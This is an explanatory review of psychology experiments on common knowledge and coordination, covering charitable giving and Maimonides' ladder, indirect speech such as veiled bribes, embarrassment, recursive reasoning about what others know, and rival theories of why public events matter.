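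Players who arrived at 8:30 were typically very confident. But half of their colleagues had arrived at 8:40, and about one in ten of those went to the office, so the risk of failing to meet was at least 5 percent. At that risk, saying "very certain" costs an average of about 47 cents, compared with about 34 cents for "quite certain", the next level down. Players who overlooked this had presumably noticed that their colleague had time for coffee, but had not considered what the colleague knew about them. They may have stopped thinking once they saw that both of them were in time, rather than mistaken their knowledge for common knowledge.

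(The instructions didn't help. They advised players to give an honest estimate of the chance of a match, but the penalties for canteen choices favour understatement. Someone who thinks a meeting in the canteen is 70 percent likely loses least by saying that she is very uncertain.)

The answers after the game are harder to interpret. A participant may have taken a "safe" time to mean one at which both colleagues are certain to be early enough for coffee. By that standard, 8:40 is a good answer, though 8:50 is not. The question about common knowledge is also ambiguous. In everyday English, something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, and at 8:10 both colleagues know that they are in time. Bolander and colleagues acknowledge this. The interviews are more convincing, because some students insisted that low cards carried no risk at all, but there were only 12 students.

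The students also played without pay, although one of the Danish classes could win prizes. This matters less for the main result, because the Mechanical Turk players had money at stake and behaved much the same way.

A more serious gap is that the experiment had no condition with common knowledge. To show that people treat shared knowledge as if it were common, an experimenter has to know what they do when it is common. On some mornings, the experimenter could announce to both players that both had arrived before 9:00. Many players at 8:50 would probably switch to the canteen, but they would also be learning something new about their colleague. Players at 8:30 already know that both are in time, and that both know it, so any change in their behaviour would come from the higher layers of knowledge. Nearly all of them choose the canteen anyway, so their certainty ratings are the best measure.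 If the announcement didn't change those ratings either, the case for an illusion would be much stronger.

The results seem hard to reconcile with the butcher and baker experiments, where about half of the participants refused to take the risk even with second-order knowledge. Bolander and colleagues point out that those participants read exactly who knew what, while theirs had to work it out from a bus timetable. People may respond to a gap in knowledge only when a story draws attention to it. But the difference may also arise because the baker had a safe choice, dinner rolls, which paid the same whatever the butcher did. An experiment could separate the two explanations by charging a player who goes to the office the same small penalty wherever the colleague goes. If people still chose the canteen as often at 8:40, the lack of a safe choice could no longer explain it.

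## Judgements of charity, blunt speech and embarrassment

In most of the experiments so far, participants had to make a choice, such as whether to invest or go to the canteen. Psychologists have also asked people to judge what somebody else did, and varied who in the story knew about it. A participant who rates a gift or a bribe has no partner to match and loses nothing by giving an odd answer. Her ratings can show that she distinguishes common knowledge from lesser knowledge and attaches social meaning to the difference, but not that anyone coordinates better because of it.

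### Maimonides' ladder

The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides ranked eight ways of giving to the poor. The best is help that frees a person from needing charity, such as an interest-free loan to start a business, and the worst is a grudging gift. Four of the ways in between differ in whether the giver knows who receives the gift and whether the recipient knows who gave it.

- **Second rung:** neither side knows the other. Donors leave money in a secret chamber of a temple, and the poor collect it in secret.
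- **Third rung:** only the donor knows who the other is, as when someone leaves a gift on a doorstep.
- **Fourth rung:** only the recipient knows. Sages carried coins in a scarf slung over their backs, so that the poor could take them unseen.
- **Fifth rung:** both know, because the donor hands over the money in person, before anyone asks for it.

Maimonides wanted people to do good for its own sake and to spare the recipient embarrassment. In *Maimonides' Ladder*, De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues (2019) explain his ranking of charitable gifts differently. They argue that people look for generous partners, and that a gift is better evidence of a donor's character when he can expect nothing in return. A donor whom the recipient can identify may gain a good reputation. If each knows who the other is and both know this, the recipient also owes the donor a favour, and the donor knows whom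 to ask for it. They compare this to a loan contract, which makes a debt common knowledge between lender and borrower.

Three experiments on Mechanical Turk tested the idea. Participants read about donors who each gave $50 to a family after a disaster and chose whether they and the family would see each other's photos. Participants then rated how charitable each donor was, from 0 (very selfish) to 100 (very charitable). The first experiment had 358 participants and was about hurricane victims whom the donor did not know. The next two, with 307 and 292 participants, were set in a flooded small town where everyone knows everyone. Each participant rated all four donors in the first two experiments and one donor in the third.

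| Who sees a photo of the other side | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.5 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Only the donor | 79.3 | 82.7 | 81.8 |
| Only the family | 67.7 | 69.6 | 67.9 |
| Both, as common knowledge | 73.9 | 72.0 | 67.6 |

The ratings follow the ladder except at its last step. In the first two experiments, people rated a donor who exchanged photos as slightly more charitable than one who only sent his own, and in the third they rated the two equally. So people do not always like a gift least when it is common knowledge. The experiments also do not compare common knowledge with shared knowledge, because in the other three arrangements at least one side does not know who the other is.

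### Shared against common knowledge

Only the fourth experiment made that comparison. Its 181 participants each read about one of three donors. The first stayed anonymous, and the second exchanged photos with the family. The third left both photos with a townsperson, who let each side decide in private whether to look at the other's. Both looked, so each knew who the other was without knowing whether the other had looked.

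Participants rated the anonymous donor 88 on average, the donor with the optional photos 80 and the donor who exchanged photos 71. The nine-point gap between the last two has a margin of error of about seven points, so it is probably real but could be quite small. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the gap to the firmer obligation that common knowledge places on the family.

A more ordinary explanation is that participants may have preferred the donor who didn't push himself forward. The donor with the optional photos left the family free not to find out who he was, while the other donor made sure that they would. His rating of 80 is close to the 82 or 83 that hidden donors received in the small-town experiments, which suggests that participants saw him as nearly anonymous. An experiment could test this by describing a donor who arranges for both sides to see the photos but for neither to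 learn that the other has looked. The family would then have no more choice than in an exchange, and the two cases would differ only in whether each side knew that the other had looked.

Even a clean result would not show how many layers of knowledge people need. The two sides in the optional version, like the hikers who had both seen the storm, were one layer short of the second-order knowledge in the butcher and baker stories. A donor who knows that the family has recognised him can already hope for a favour, so that one extra layer could explain the whole gap.

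### Debt, friendship or showing off

Distrust of any donor who lets himself be seen could explain the largest drop in the table, the 12 to 14 points between donors who only saw the family's photo and donors who only sent their own. It would not explain why donors who saw the family's photo while staying hidden scored seven or eight points lower than fully anonymous ones, since the family could not identify them. According to the debt theory, such a donor could still reveal himself later and ask for something. Maimonides' concern for embarrassment explains this drop equally well, since a family may not want anyone to know that it needed charity.

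The second experiment provides better evidence against simple suspicion. Participants also rated how much each donor wanted to improve his reputation with the family and with the wider community. Their suspicion rose with each step of the ladder and was highest for the donor who exchanged photos. Yet they did not think him less charitable than the donor who only sent his picture, so something must have offset the suspicion.

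The third experiment points to friendliness. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the photo-exchanging donor's interest in getting to know the family at 66, compared with 44 for the donor who only sent his photo. They also thought he was more likely to see the family as his equals (52 against 41). The more interested in a relationship they thought he was, the more charitable they tended to rate him (a correlation of 0.65). This may be because participants who like a donor credit him with good qualities in general. The researchers found no such correlation for hidden donors, which is some evidence against that explanation, but ratings of hidden donors were bunched near the top of the scale, leaving less room for a correlation.

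A gift known to both sides can therefore start a debt, which makes the donor look calculating, or a relationship, which makes him look warm. A theory that allows both effects can fit almost any result. Two follow-up experiments tested the debt explanation more fairly by stating that the donor needed a favour, either from the family or from its friends. If debt were the main concern, exchanging photos should now have looked worse than sending one, but participants still rated the two donors about the same. Either debt matters less than the researchers proposed, or friendliness happened to cancel it out each time.

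### How much a larger gift helps

In the fifth experiment, 1,560 people compared a donor who gave $10,000 anonymously with one who revealed himself and gave the same amount or more. The table shows how many thought the revealed donor was more charitable. Each figure is based on 52 to 68 people.

| Revealed donor's gift | Sends his photo | Exchanges photos | Gives in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4% | 12% | 13% |
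| $20,000 | 33% | 57% | 65% |
| $50,000 | 45% | 71% | 73% |
| $1,000,000 | 47% | – | – |

When the donor who sent his photo gave $50,000 or more, participants were split about evenly between him and the anonymous donor. The larger gift removed his disadvantage but didn't give him a lead. According to the paper's abstract, even a gift a hundred times larger cannot make up for the disapproval of a donor who reveals himself, which slightly overstates the result.

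The comparison between the columns is more informative. Giving money face to face creates common knowledge most plainly, yet participants judged it less harshly than the other visible ways of giving. If common knowledge made a gift look like a loan, we would expect them to judge it most harshly.

People's priorities changed when they imagined needing the money. In a sixth experiment with 114 participants, 85 percent of those who imagined being flood victims preferred $20,000 from a donor who included his photo to $10,000 from an anonymous one. Only 48 percent of observers thought the $20,000 donor was more charitable. De Freitas and colleagues call this a kind of moral hypocrisy, but the two groups answered different questions. When the imagined victims were also asked who was more charitable, 65 percent chose the $20,000 donor, which was not significantly different from the observers' result.

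### Hints and blunt requests

People sometimes take care to avoid common knowledge. A driver who suggests to a police officer that "maybe the best thing would be to take care of this here" is offering a bribe, and the officer very likely knows it. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) argue that hints protect a speaker who doesn't know what kind of person he is dealing with. A corrupt officer can take the money, while an honest one has too little evidence to make an arrest.

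Some hints fool nobody, such as an invitation at the end of a date to come up and see some etchings. Lee and Pinker explain these hints in terms of common knowledge. They treat a relationship as a coordination game in which two people have to agree on whether they are colleagues, friends or lovers. If a woman declines the invitation, she may be nearly certain of what the man meant, and he may be nearly certain that she turned him down. But she can wonder whether he understood her refusal, and he can wonder whether she thinks he missed it. This doubt lets them carry on as friends, which would be much harder after a blunt proposition.

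In their experiment, 31 Harvard students read stories about a bribe, a sexual advance and a threat, each worded in four ways from vague to overt. They estimated how certain the hearer would be of the speaker's meaning, how certain the speaker would be that the hearer had understood, and so on through several layers. For the overt bribe, which offered the officer $50, all but one student put the officer's certainty at 100 percent. For the thinly veiled version quoted above, the most common answer was 99 percent. Certainty stayed close to 100 percent at every layer for the overt wording but fell with each further layer for the hints.

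The answer sheet may have encouraged the difference of one percentage point between a blunt bribe and a thinly veiled hint. It listed 99 and 100 percent as separate options beside broad ranges such as 51 to 98. Each student also read all four wordings, and 99 was the obvious way to mark one as slightly less clear.

Certainty also fell partly because of how the researchers calculated it. At the deeper layers, students had to assume that the earlier ones were certain, and the researchers then multiplied the answers together. A student who says 90 percent at each of three layers ends up at 73 percent, although her doubts never grew. In the students' own answers, before this multiplication, the wording mattered less at the deeper layers. Each step towards bluntness in the bribe story added about 18 points to the officer's certainty of what the driver meant, but only about 13 at the deepest layer.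 The firmest finding is that students thought a blunt sentence would make every layer certain at once, as a loudspeaker announcement is supposed to.

The difference between being 99 and 100 percent sure should hardly matter to anyone who weighs probabilities. If people were 99 percent sure at every layer, they would have common *p*-belief with *p* = 0.99, which is usually close enough to common knowledge for coordination. Lee and Pinker's explanation therefore requires people to treat complete certainty as a threshold, and to behave as if nothing had happened until somebody crosses it. With each step towards bluntness, students' ratings of how easily the man and woman could resume their friendship fell by about one point on a seven-point scale. But a blunt proposition is cruder as well as clearer, and its crudeness alone might spoil a friendship. A sharper test would have the woman overhear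 the man telling someone plainly what he wants from her, keeping his words the same and varying only whether he notices her.

One prediction failed. According to the theory, hints also protect a speaker from gossip, because people who hear about a hint second-hand should be less sure what it meant. Students instead expected the woman's friend to be more certain than the woman herself that the man had made an advance. The researchers call this an anomaly and correctly point out that only the blunt wording left nobody in any doubt. But a hint gives the speaker little protection from gossip if people who hear about it second-hand are more certain of its meaning than the person it was addressed to.

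Researchers also dispute whether hints are simply a form of politeness. In a separate experiment, Lee and Pinker asked 114 people what a speaker would say. For the sexual advance, 91 percent chose a hint, compared with 86 percent for the threat and 58 percent for the bribe. When a new employee needed help with a difficult analysis, no more than 34 percent chose a hint, even when the favour was large and the other person was a supervisor. Most preferred to ask directly, often with an apology. Terkourafi, in *The puzzle of indirect speech*, nevertheless disputes that hints are separate from politeness. Pinker, in *Indirect Speech, Politeness, Deniability, and Relationship Negotiation*, replies that the theory adds to the older accounts of hints as cooperation. The students' ratings do not settle the dispute, because they concern how a hint affects what people know, not why a speaker chooses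 one.

### Embarrassment

In an example from the Association for Psychological Science, you are out with colleagues after work, entertaining them in a restaurant with an imitation of a coworker, when you see him standing at the bar. If he heard you but doesn't know that you noticed him, the two of you can greet each other as usual in the morning, but it is much harder to pretend nothing happened once your eyes have met.

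Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker (2018) connect self-conscious emotions to coordination in *Common knowledge, coordination, and the logic of self-conscious emotions*. Thomas had told the Harvard Gazette in 2015 that guilt, pride and shame are sensitive to common knowledge. A 2019 review, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing*, includes self-conscious emotions among the areas where people distinguish common knowledge from private or merely shared knowledge.

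For embarrassment, too, the important comparison is with shared knowledge. Anyone who cares what others think will feel worse when a coworker has heard the joke than when he hasn't, and explaining this takes only one layer of knowledge. If it feels worse still when he also knows that you saw him, his opinion of the joke can't be the reason, because he had heard it either way. The extra discomfort might come from a threat to the relationship, as the coordination account implies, or from having to respond on the spot, such as by apologising or laughing it off. A witness you will never meet again would help to separate these explanations, because there would be no relationship to protect.

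Pinker has since extended the argument to outward signs of emotion. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding* (2025), he proposes that laughing, crying and blushing create common knowledge. A person in tears sees through the same tears that everyone else can see, so each side knows the other has noticed. Lee and Pinker mention Darwin's observation that one person's blushing often makes the onlooker feel awkward as well. The onlooker may feel awkward because they can no longer pretend to have missed the blunder, or simply because they feel sorry for the person blushing.

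## What people infer from a public event

Most experiments on coordination recorded what participants chose but did not show why publicity affected their choices. A baker who makes hot dog buns after a loudspeaker announcement may have concluded that the butcher knows the price, knows that she knows it, and so on. Or the announcement may have made her want to join in without any such reasoning. To investigate this, De Freitas and colleagues asked people what the witnesses of an event know about each other.

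The researchers expected people to draw such conclusions because people, unlike corals, coordinate on things that evolution cannot have prepared them for. For example, an advertisement like the one for the Macintosh can hardly reassure buyers of a new technology unless they infer something about what other viewers know.

### A thought that contains itself

A short thought can contain endless layers of knowledge about what others know if it refers to itself. In the researchers' version, Ed and Sally are each aware of what happened, "and all this is something they both know". "This" refers to the whole sentence, including the claim that they both know it, so anyone who accepts the sentence can work out a third layer or a thirtieth if they need it.

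The event also has to be noticeable in public. Suppose each resident of an apartment building looks through a crack in the drapes and sees somebody vandalising the courtyard. The vandalism is obvious, but each resident has only private knowledge of it, because none of them can see the others looking.

A public event justifies belief in any number of layers, but no finite number of layers amounts to common knowledge. Even so, people may sometimes do well to guess that there is common knowledge when they have evidence of only a few layers. Similarly, a child who learns a new word from one adult will assume that other English speakers know it, which is usually right, although the word could be a private family joke. De Freitas and colleagues predicted that people would mostly infer common knowledge from public events, which is valid, and occasionally from a few layers, which is not.

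### Edward, Sally and the car crash

For the first study, the researchers recruited 69 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 60, leaving out nine who failed questions about the topic of the story. Each participant read three stories about two people called Edward and Sally, one story in each of three versions. In one story, Edward is watering a garden that he shares with his neighbour Sally when a car crashes in the street in front of him.

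- **Asymmetrical:** Sally's roommate sees the crash from a window. She phones Sally to tell her about it, and mentions that Edward saw it. Sally now knows that Edward knows, but Edward has no information about her.
- **Reciprocal:** The roommate makes the same call, then goes outside and tells Edward all about it. Edward now knows that Sally has heard about the crash and that she knows he saw it. Sally does not know that he has found this out.
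- **Public:** Edward and Sally are in the garden together, talking and watering, when the car crashes in front of both of them.

With the story still in view, participants used a slider from 1 to 100 to rate how certain they were that Edward was thinking each of four things. The first was that a car crash had just happened. The second was "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", which the researchers count as two layers. The remaining statements extended this to four layers and six. (Since these are Edward's own thoughts, two layers here means that he knows that she knows that he knows, which is third-order knowledge as defined earlier.)

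The researchers compared the ratings with those an ideal observer would give. This observer infers common knowledge from a public event and, if there is no public event, attributes only the layers of knowledge that the story supports.

| Version of the story | The crash itself | Two layers | Four or six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetrical | certain | no | no |
| Reciprocal | certain | certain | no |
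| Public | certain | certain | certain |

### Confidence at two, four and six layers

When the crash or other event was public, participants rated their certainty that Edward was thinking of the event itself at 87.7 on average. For the statements with two, four and six layers, the averages were 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5. Like an ideal observer, participants were much less confident about all three layered statements in the asymmetrical version, and about the four- and six-layer statements in the reciprocal version.

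When information was public, most of the fall in confidence came between the event and the first statement about what Sally knew. Ratings fell by less than four points over the next four layers. If every two layers had reduced confidence by the same proportion as the first two, the rating would have fallen to about 66 at four layers and 58 at six. The nearly flat ratings fit better with participants making a single judgement that everything was public than with their going through the layers and finding a new reason for doubt at each one.

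At least some participants must have read the longer statements to the end, because in the reciprocal version people were less willing to accept them than the two-layer one. Flat ratings could also come from participants who stopped reading, since all three statements began with the same words, but those participants would have given flat ratings in both versions.

The wording of the question may have lowered the ratings. It asked whether Edward was *thinking* these things, and just after seeing a car crash he is probably not thinking that his neighbour understands that he realises that she knows he saw it. A participant who took the question literally could have given a low rating even if she had no doubt that Edward would agree with the statement if asked.

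### Eighteen layers

The researchers avoided this problem by using a sentence that nobody could be expected to think through. It begins "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realizes that I understand" and continues in the same way for 18 layers. Participants read about three commentators, Art, Bart and Hart, who all find the sentence difficult to think about, and chose the one they agreed with instead of rating the sentence themselves. Art believes that Edward and Sally both know that they both know, however many more clauses anyone adds. Bart believes that they do not, and Hart thinks there is no way to tell.

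In the public versions, 63.3 percent of participants agreed with Art, compared with 23.3 percent in the asymmetrical ones. De Freitas and colleagues count 13.3 percent as having wrongly rejected the deep belief in the public case. These must be the participants who sided with Bart, which leaves about 23 percent for Hart. More than a third of participants therefore did not reach the ideal observer's conclusion in the public versions.

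The method has participants choose a commentator because this is much easier than following the sentence, but it also limits what we can conclude from their answers. Art's position contains the words "both know that they both know (and so on)". A participant who remembers that Edward and Sally were standing side by side could pick Art because this sounds like a long-winded way of saying that they both saw it. She would have the sense of publicity that the researchers propose, without necessarily having inferred any layers of knowledge from it.

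Bart's position is also awkwardly worded. He believes that Edward and Sally "both do not know" that they both know. In the asymmetrical story, Sally does know that they both know about the crash, and only Edward doesn't. A careful participant might therefore reject Bart and choose Hart, or even Art.

### Coffee in the library

People might understand a situation but struggle to follow sentences about it. Children, for example, can recognise false beliefs from a person's actions years before they recognise them in a spoken story. The second study therefore replaced the stories with animations, and 57 participants from the online platform Prolific watched them (two others failed attention checks). Edward and Sally are now security guards in a library where a student spills coffee. Arrows extend from the guards' eyes to whatever they are looking at.

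In the private version, Sally and Edward see the spill from separate aisles and cannot see each other. In the reciprocal version, Sally peers through a gap in the shelves and sees Edward looking at the spill. Edward then looks through another gap and sees her looking at it, without realising that she has seen him. In the doubly reciprocal version, they later watch security footage in separate offices, and each discovers that the other had seen them looking. In the public version, they stand in full view of each other.

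"Reciprocal" has a different meaning in the second study than in the first. In the second study's reciprocal version, set in the library, Edward knows only that Sally saw the spill. In the first study's, set in the garden, he also knew that she knew about him. In the library he learns this only from the footage. The first study's reciprocal version therefore corresponds to the second study's doubly reciprocal one.

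Every participant watched all four versions. When the spill was public, they were almost as confident that Edward had two, four and six layers of knowledge as they were that he knew about the spill. When it was private, their ratings for the layered statements averaged only 30 to 36. On the 18-layer question, 89.5 percent agreed with Art in the public version and 17.5 percent in the private one, a larger gap than before.

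With 57 participants, the first of these figures has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the increase from 63 percent in the first study is probably real. But the increase may not be due to using pictures instead of words, because several other things changed too. The participants came from a different platform, and they saw the same spill four times with different lines of sight, which made that difference hard to miss. The researchers also clarified the wording of the rated statements.

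One of the written stories may also have been flawed. In it, Sally complains to her boss about Edward's childish ringtone. In the public version, Edward's phone then rings loudly with that tune, which reveals that he is nearby, but the story does not mention that he heard the complaint. A participant who was unsure whether he had heard it had good reason to doubt every layer of who knew what.

### How much the ideal pattern explains

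De Freitas and colleagues used a regression to test how closely the ratings followed the ideal observer. It measured how much of the variation in the ratings three patterns could together explain. The first was the ideal observer's ratings. The second was a steady decline as statements got longer, on the assumption that longer ones are harder to keep in mind. The third allowed the decline to be steeper in some versions than in others.

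The table gives the percentage of variation that the three patterns account for together, then the part that only one of them can account for. "Averages" are the mean ratings for each combination of version and number of layers. There are 12 combinations in the first study and 16 in the second.

| | First study, averages | First study, individuals | Second study, averages | Second study, individuals |
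|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 90.5 | 30.5 | 74.4 | 29.2 |
| Only the ideal observer | 37.4 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 15.4 |
| Only the steady decline | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Only the differences in slope | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The separate parts add up to less than the total because the patterns overlap. An ideal observer's ratings also fall with more layers whenever the event is not public, so the regression cannot attribute much of the decline to one pattern alone.

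The ideal pattern clearly explains more of the variation among individuals than the other two, but it uniquely explains only 12.6 and 15.4 percent. All three patterns together leave about 70 percent unexplained. The fit to the averages looks much better because averaging removes most of this variation.

Some of the unexplained variation is harmless, since one participant may give a 70 where another would give a 95, and people move sliders carelessly. The rest could come from people reasoning in quite different ways. An average of 72.5 at six layers might mean that nearly everyone was fairly confident, or that about three quarters were certain and the others thought the idea absurd. The regression does not show how many individual participants gave ratings in roughly the ideal order, which would be useful to know.

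### Losing layers

De Freitas and colleagues name two mistakes people make in tracking knowledge. In "recursion collapse", people lose track of some layers of knowledge. In "recursion extrapolation", they add layers that the situation does not support.

Their own evidence that people lose track of layers is mixed. They take the decline in confidence with longer statements as a sign of mental effort. In the first study, this steady decline accounted for a small but significant part of the ratings. In the second, its separate contribution to individual ratings was close to zero and not significant, though the slope differed slightly between versions. Animations may have made the layers easier to follow, but participants still had to read the same kind of long sentences.

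*Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* (Wilson, Hruby and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. Earlier researchers had reported that most adults could follow four or five layers of thoughts about thoughts, but Wilson and colleagues noticed that people could often answer the test questions correctly by following only part of the chain. They wrote new stories in which characters held different beliefs, so that most shortcuts led to a wrong answer. In one, a child's drawing moves around a house and garden while family members come and go, and participants have to work out where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is.

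Participants answered 80 percent of the older five-layer questions correctly and 17 percent of the new ones. Guessing among the seven possible answers would have given 14 percent. A second group scored 15 percent. Other participants got 45 percent right when the researchers offered a £10 bonus for a perfect score, encouraged them to take their time and led them up to the final question one layer at a time.

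The same shortcut works for any public event, because the right answer is "yes" at every depth. A participant who considers one layer and stops will agree with the 18-layer belief, just like one who follows every layer. High ratings for public events therefore can't be evidence of layer-by-layer reasoning. But this supports De Freitas and colleagues' main idea. If most people can't follow five layers even with the story in front of them, the 89.5 percent who sided with Art must have relied on something other than counting layers, and the openness of the event is the obvious candidate.

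### Adding layers

De Freitas and colleagues see the opposite mistake in the ratings for events that were not public. An ideal observer would have rated Edward's unsupported thoughts at the bottom of the scale, but participants rated them well above that. The researchers compare this to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that other people know what we know. Here the participants would be making that assumption on Edward's behalf.

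De Freitas and Pinker made this mistake themselves when designing the second study. They assumed that asymmetrical knowledge supports two layers, and Huang noticed that it doesn't only after they had designed the study without a question about a single layer. As a result, the ratings could not distinguish the private version from the reciprocal one. De Freitas and colleagues report this in a footnote as an example of their own finding.

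A rating of 30 does not necessarily mean that somebody added a layer, though, since many people avoid the ends of a scale. The researchers reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because participants attributed more unsupported layers in the reciprocal stories than in the asymmetrical ones, and a general reluctance to use the bottom of the scale would have affected both equally. This is a fair point about the difference between the two versions, but it does not show how much of the remaining 30 points comes from layers participants actually added.

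Research on the curse of knowledge shows why a comparison group matters. In a well-known experiment, Vicki puts her violin in a blue box and leaves, and her sister moves it. Participants estimate the chance that Vicki will look first in each of four boxes. Those who knew the violin was now in the red box gave that box 34 percent, but those who did not know where it was gave it 23 percent, so knowing added only 11 points. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) repeated the experiment seven times with larger samples and found an effect less than half as large as the original. De Freitas and colleagues could have set a similar baseline by asking about a thought that Edward had no reason to have.

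Participants may also have used common sense. A car crash is loud, so Edward could reasonably suspect that a neighbour in the same building had heard it, looked out and seen him in the garden. The ideal observer gives this possibility no weight because the story doesn't mention it.

We can roughly estimate how much guessing affected answers to the 18-layer question, because someone who picks a commentator at random has a one-in-three chance of choosing Art. Suppose that everyone who failed to choose Art in the public version was guessing, and that people guessed equally often in the other versions. In the first study, guessing would then account for about 18 of the 23 percent who chose Art in the asymmetrical version, leaving little sign that people added layers. In the second study, it would account for only about 5 of the 17.5 percent who chose Art in the private version, so some people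 probably added layers, unless they guessed more often when the event was private. Players in the Canteen Dilemma were likewise too confident when they had only a few layers of shared knowledge.

### Whether the ideal observer is right

The comparison assumes that witnesses to a public event have common knowledge of it. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that they don't, even if they reason perfectly. In the paper's example, two game show contestants, Roman and Columba, can see each other and a sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. It is plainly public information that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But people's eyes differ slightly. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows, it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she would know, it looks 298 cm tall to him. After 200 steps, the chain reaches 100 cm, so the two lack common knowledge that the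 mast is taller than 100 cm.

Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept this conclusion for the sake of argument but think it doesn't affect Lewis's conditions for common knowledge, which concern good reasons to believe. Roman can have good reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm without ruling out every alternative. He can also have good reason to believe that Columba has good reason to believe it, and so on without end.

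On this reading, Art is right about public events. De Freitas and colleagues intended the 18-layer question to measure whether people thought Edward had "reason to believe" the sentence, regardless of how much of it he could actually keep in mind. Eighteen layers would meet even Lederman's stricter standard if the steps were as small as in the sailboat example, since 18 one-centimetre steps lower the mast only to 282 cm. The objection applies to Art's further claim that the number of clauses never matters.

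### From judging to joining

The gap between public and non-public events is large enough to trust despite the small samples, which limit any finer conclusions. In the first study, only about 20 people read each version of each story. The second study used a single event, and nobody knows whether people would draw the same conclusions from a broadcast to thousands of strangers. The public versions were also the simplest. The reciprocal version of the crash involved a phone call and a conversation, while the public version involved only two people in a garden. As in the butcher and baker experiments, some participants may have favoured the public version because it was easier to follow.

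The larger limitation is that these studies measured judgements rather than behaviour. Participants had no partner and no decision to make, so the studies show that people accept deep layers of knowledge when a researcher asks about them, but not that anyone thinks of those layers before deciding whether to make hot dog buns. A person could respond to a loudspeaker announcement without thinking about what others know, and still give Art's answer when questioned afterwards.

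The experiment proposed earlier for the market game would test this. Both players hear the loudspeaker, but each has reason to think the other was out of town. A player who responds directly to public announcements would try for the joint payoff anyway, while one who considers what her partner knows would hold back. Asking both players afterwards which commentator they agreed with would show whether the people who accept deep layers are also the ones who act on them.

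## What the results show about human reasoning

The coordination games and the questions about Edward and Sally don't directly show what a baker thinks between hearing the loudspeaker and making hot dog buns. Researchers have offered five explanations of why publicity matters to her. Some can be true together, since a person could both sense what is public and think a step or two ahead. But the simplest version of each leads to a prediction that at least one of the experiments can test.

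### Five explanations

Thomas, DeScioli, De Freitas and Pinker think people have a distinct mental category for common knowledge. Their 2019 review, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing*, applies this idea to many areas of social life. Pinker, in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), writes that people are sensitive to common knowledge "almost as if we had a sense organ for this logical concept". In his account, people feel that an event is "out there" without reciting "he knows that she knows". If people do have this distinct category, they should treat a public event differently from any chain of private messages, however long.

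Pinker also cites an experiment by the psychologists Gil Diesendruck and Lori Markson. They taught three-year-olds a made-up word, such as "mef" for a dumpling press, and the children assumed that a stranger would know it too. The children did not assume this about a new fact, such as that somebody's cat liked to play with the object. Small children evidently distinguish what everybody knows from what only some people know. But to do this, a child only needs to think that the stranger knows the word, which is far short of common knowledge.

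Alternatively, people may count layers of knowledge and treat a fact as public once they reach some limit. In *Common Knowledge*, Lederman explains how somebody could defend a limit of four. Even an elaborate whisper from the professor about Maine does not make the fact feel public, which seems to show that no finite number of layers is enough. The defender would reply that a student gains the extra layers only if she understands the whisper, believes it, and knows that the others understood and believed theirs. People doubt that all this would happen, so they are right to feel that something is missing. If this explanation is correct, people should be more willing to join with each layer they can follow, and a four-layer message that everybody understood should work as well as a loudspeaker.

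People may find it hard to stop at a fixed number of layers of belief about each other's beliefs. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Lederman quotes, argues that a person who held a belief at six layers but not at the seventh would have to keep a very subtle possibility in mind. It is simpler to assume that the layers never stop. Greco (2023), in *Idealization in epistemology*, makes a similar point using complexity theory, according to Thorstad's review of the same title.

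Lederman also imagines students who can read infinitely fast. A computer sends them one layer after another, each in half the time of the last, until they have every layer. The students then have common knowledge that the professor is from Maine. Some people may still feel that the fact is not public, and if they are right, publicity involves something other than layers.

A third explanation is that a public event simply gives people an urge to act together, without any reasoning about other people's minds. De Freitas and colleagues concede that this is possible. In *Sharing the World*, the neuroscientist Frith (2025) offers a related idea about how people and other animals move around. Their brains model the same surroundings, so the models are similar, and individuals can coordinate without representing each other's models. *Human and nonhuman norms* likewise suggests that layered reasoning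 about minds may be a relatively rare way of establishing norms, because even adults find it demanding. If publicity is only a cue, a loudspeaker announcement should lead a player to try to coordinate even when she has reason to think her partner is out of town and could not hear it.

Deutchman and colleagues give publicity the more modest role of reducing uncertainty about what others will do. On their account, a private message that made a player equally confident in her partner should work just as well. The theory of common *p*-belief gives mathematical support to the idea that a high probability can replace certainty. If this account is right, publicity should have a large effect only where people doubt each other.

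Finally, people may reason for only a few steps, as in Strzalecki's explanation of the electronic mail game. Layers beyond the last step should then make no difference. Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021), in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, show in a theoretical model that planning a few steps ahead and being biased towards optimism both increase coordination. They suggest that people may coordinate well because of such biases. That would help explain why so many participants took risks that a careful player would have refused, but a model cannot establish that this was the reason.

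### What the findings rule out

The table compares the simplest version of each explanation with four findings.

| | Feeling of publicity | Counting layers | Direct cue | Estimated chance | A few steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people join after an announcement than with shared knowledge | fits | fits if people lose track of layers | fits | fits | does not fit if people stop after two steps |
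| Helping rises and falls with each layer | does not fit | fits | does not fit | fits, but leaves the pattern unexplained | fits |
| Publicity has modest effects in money games | awkward | fits | awkward | fits | fits |
| People play confidently without common knowledge | fits only as a mistake | fits | does not fit | fits | fits |

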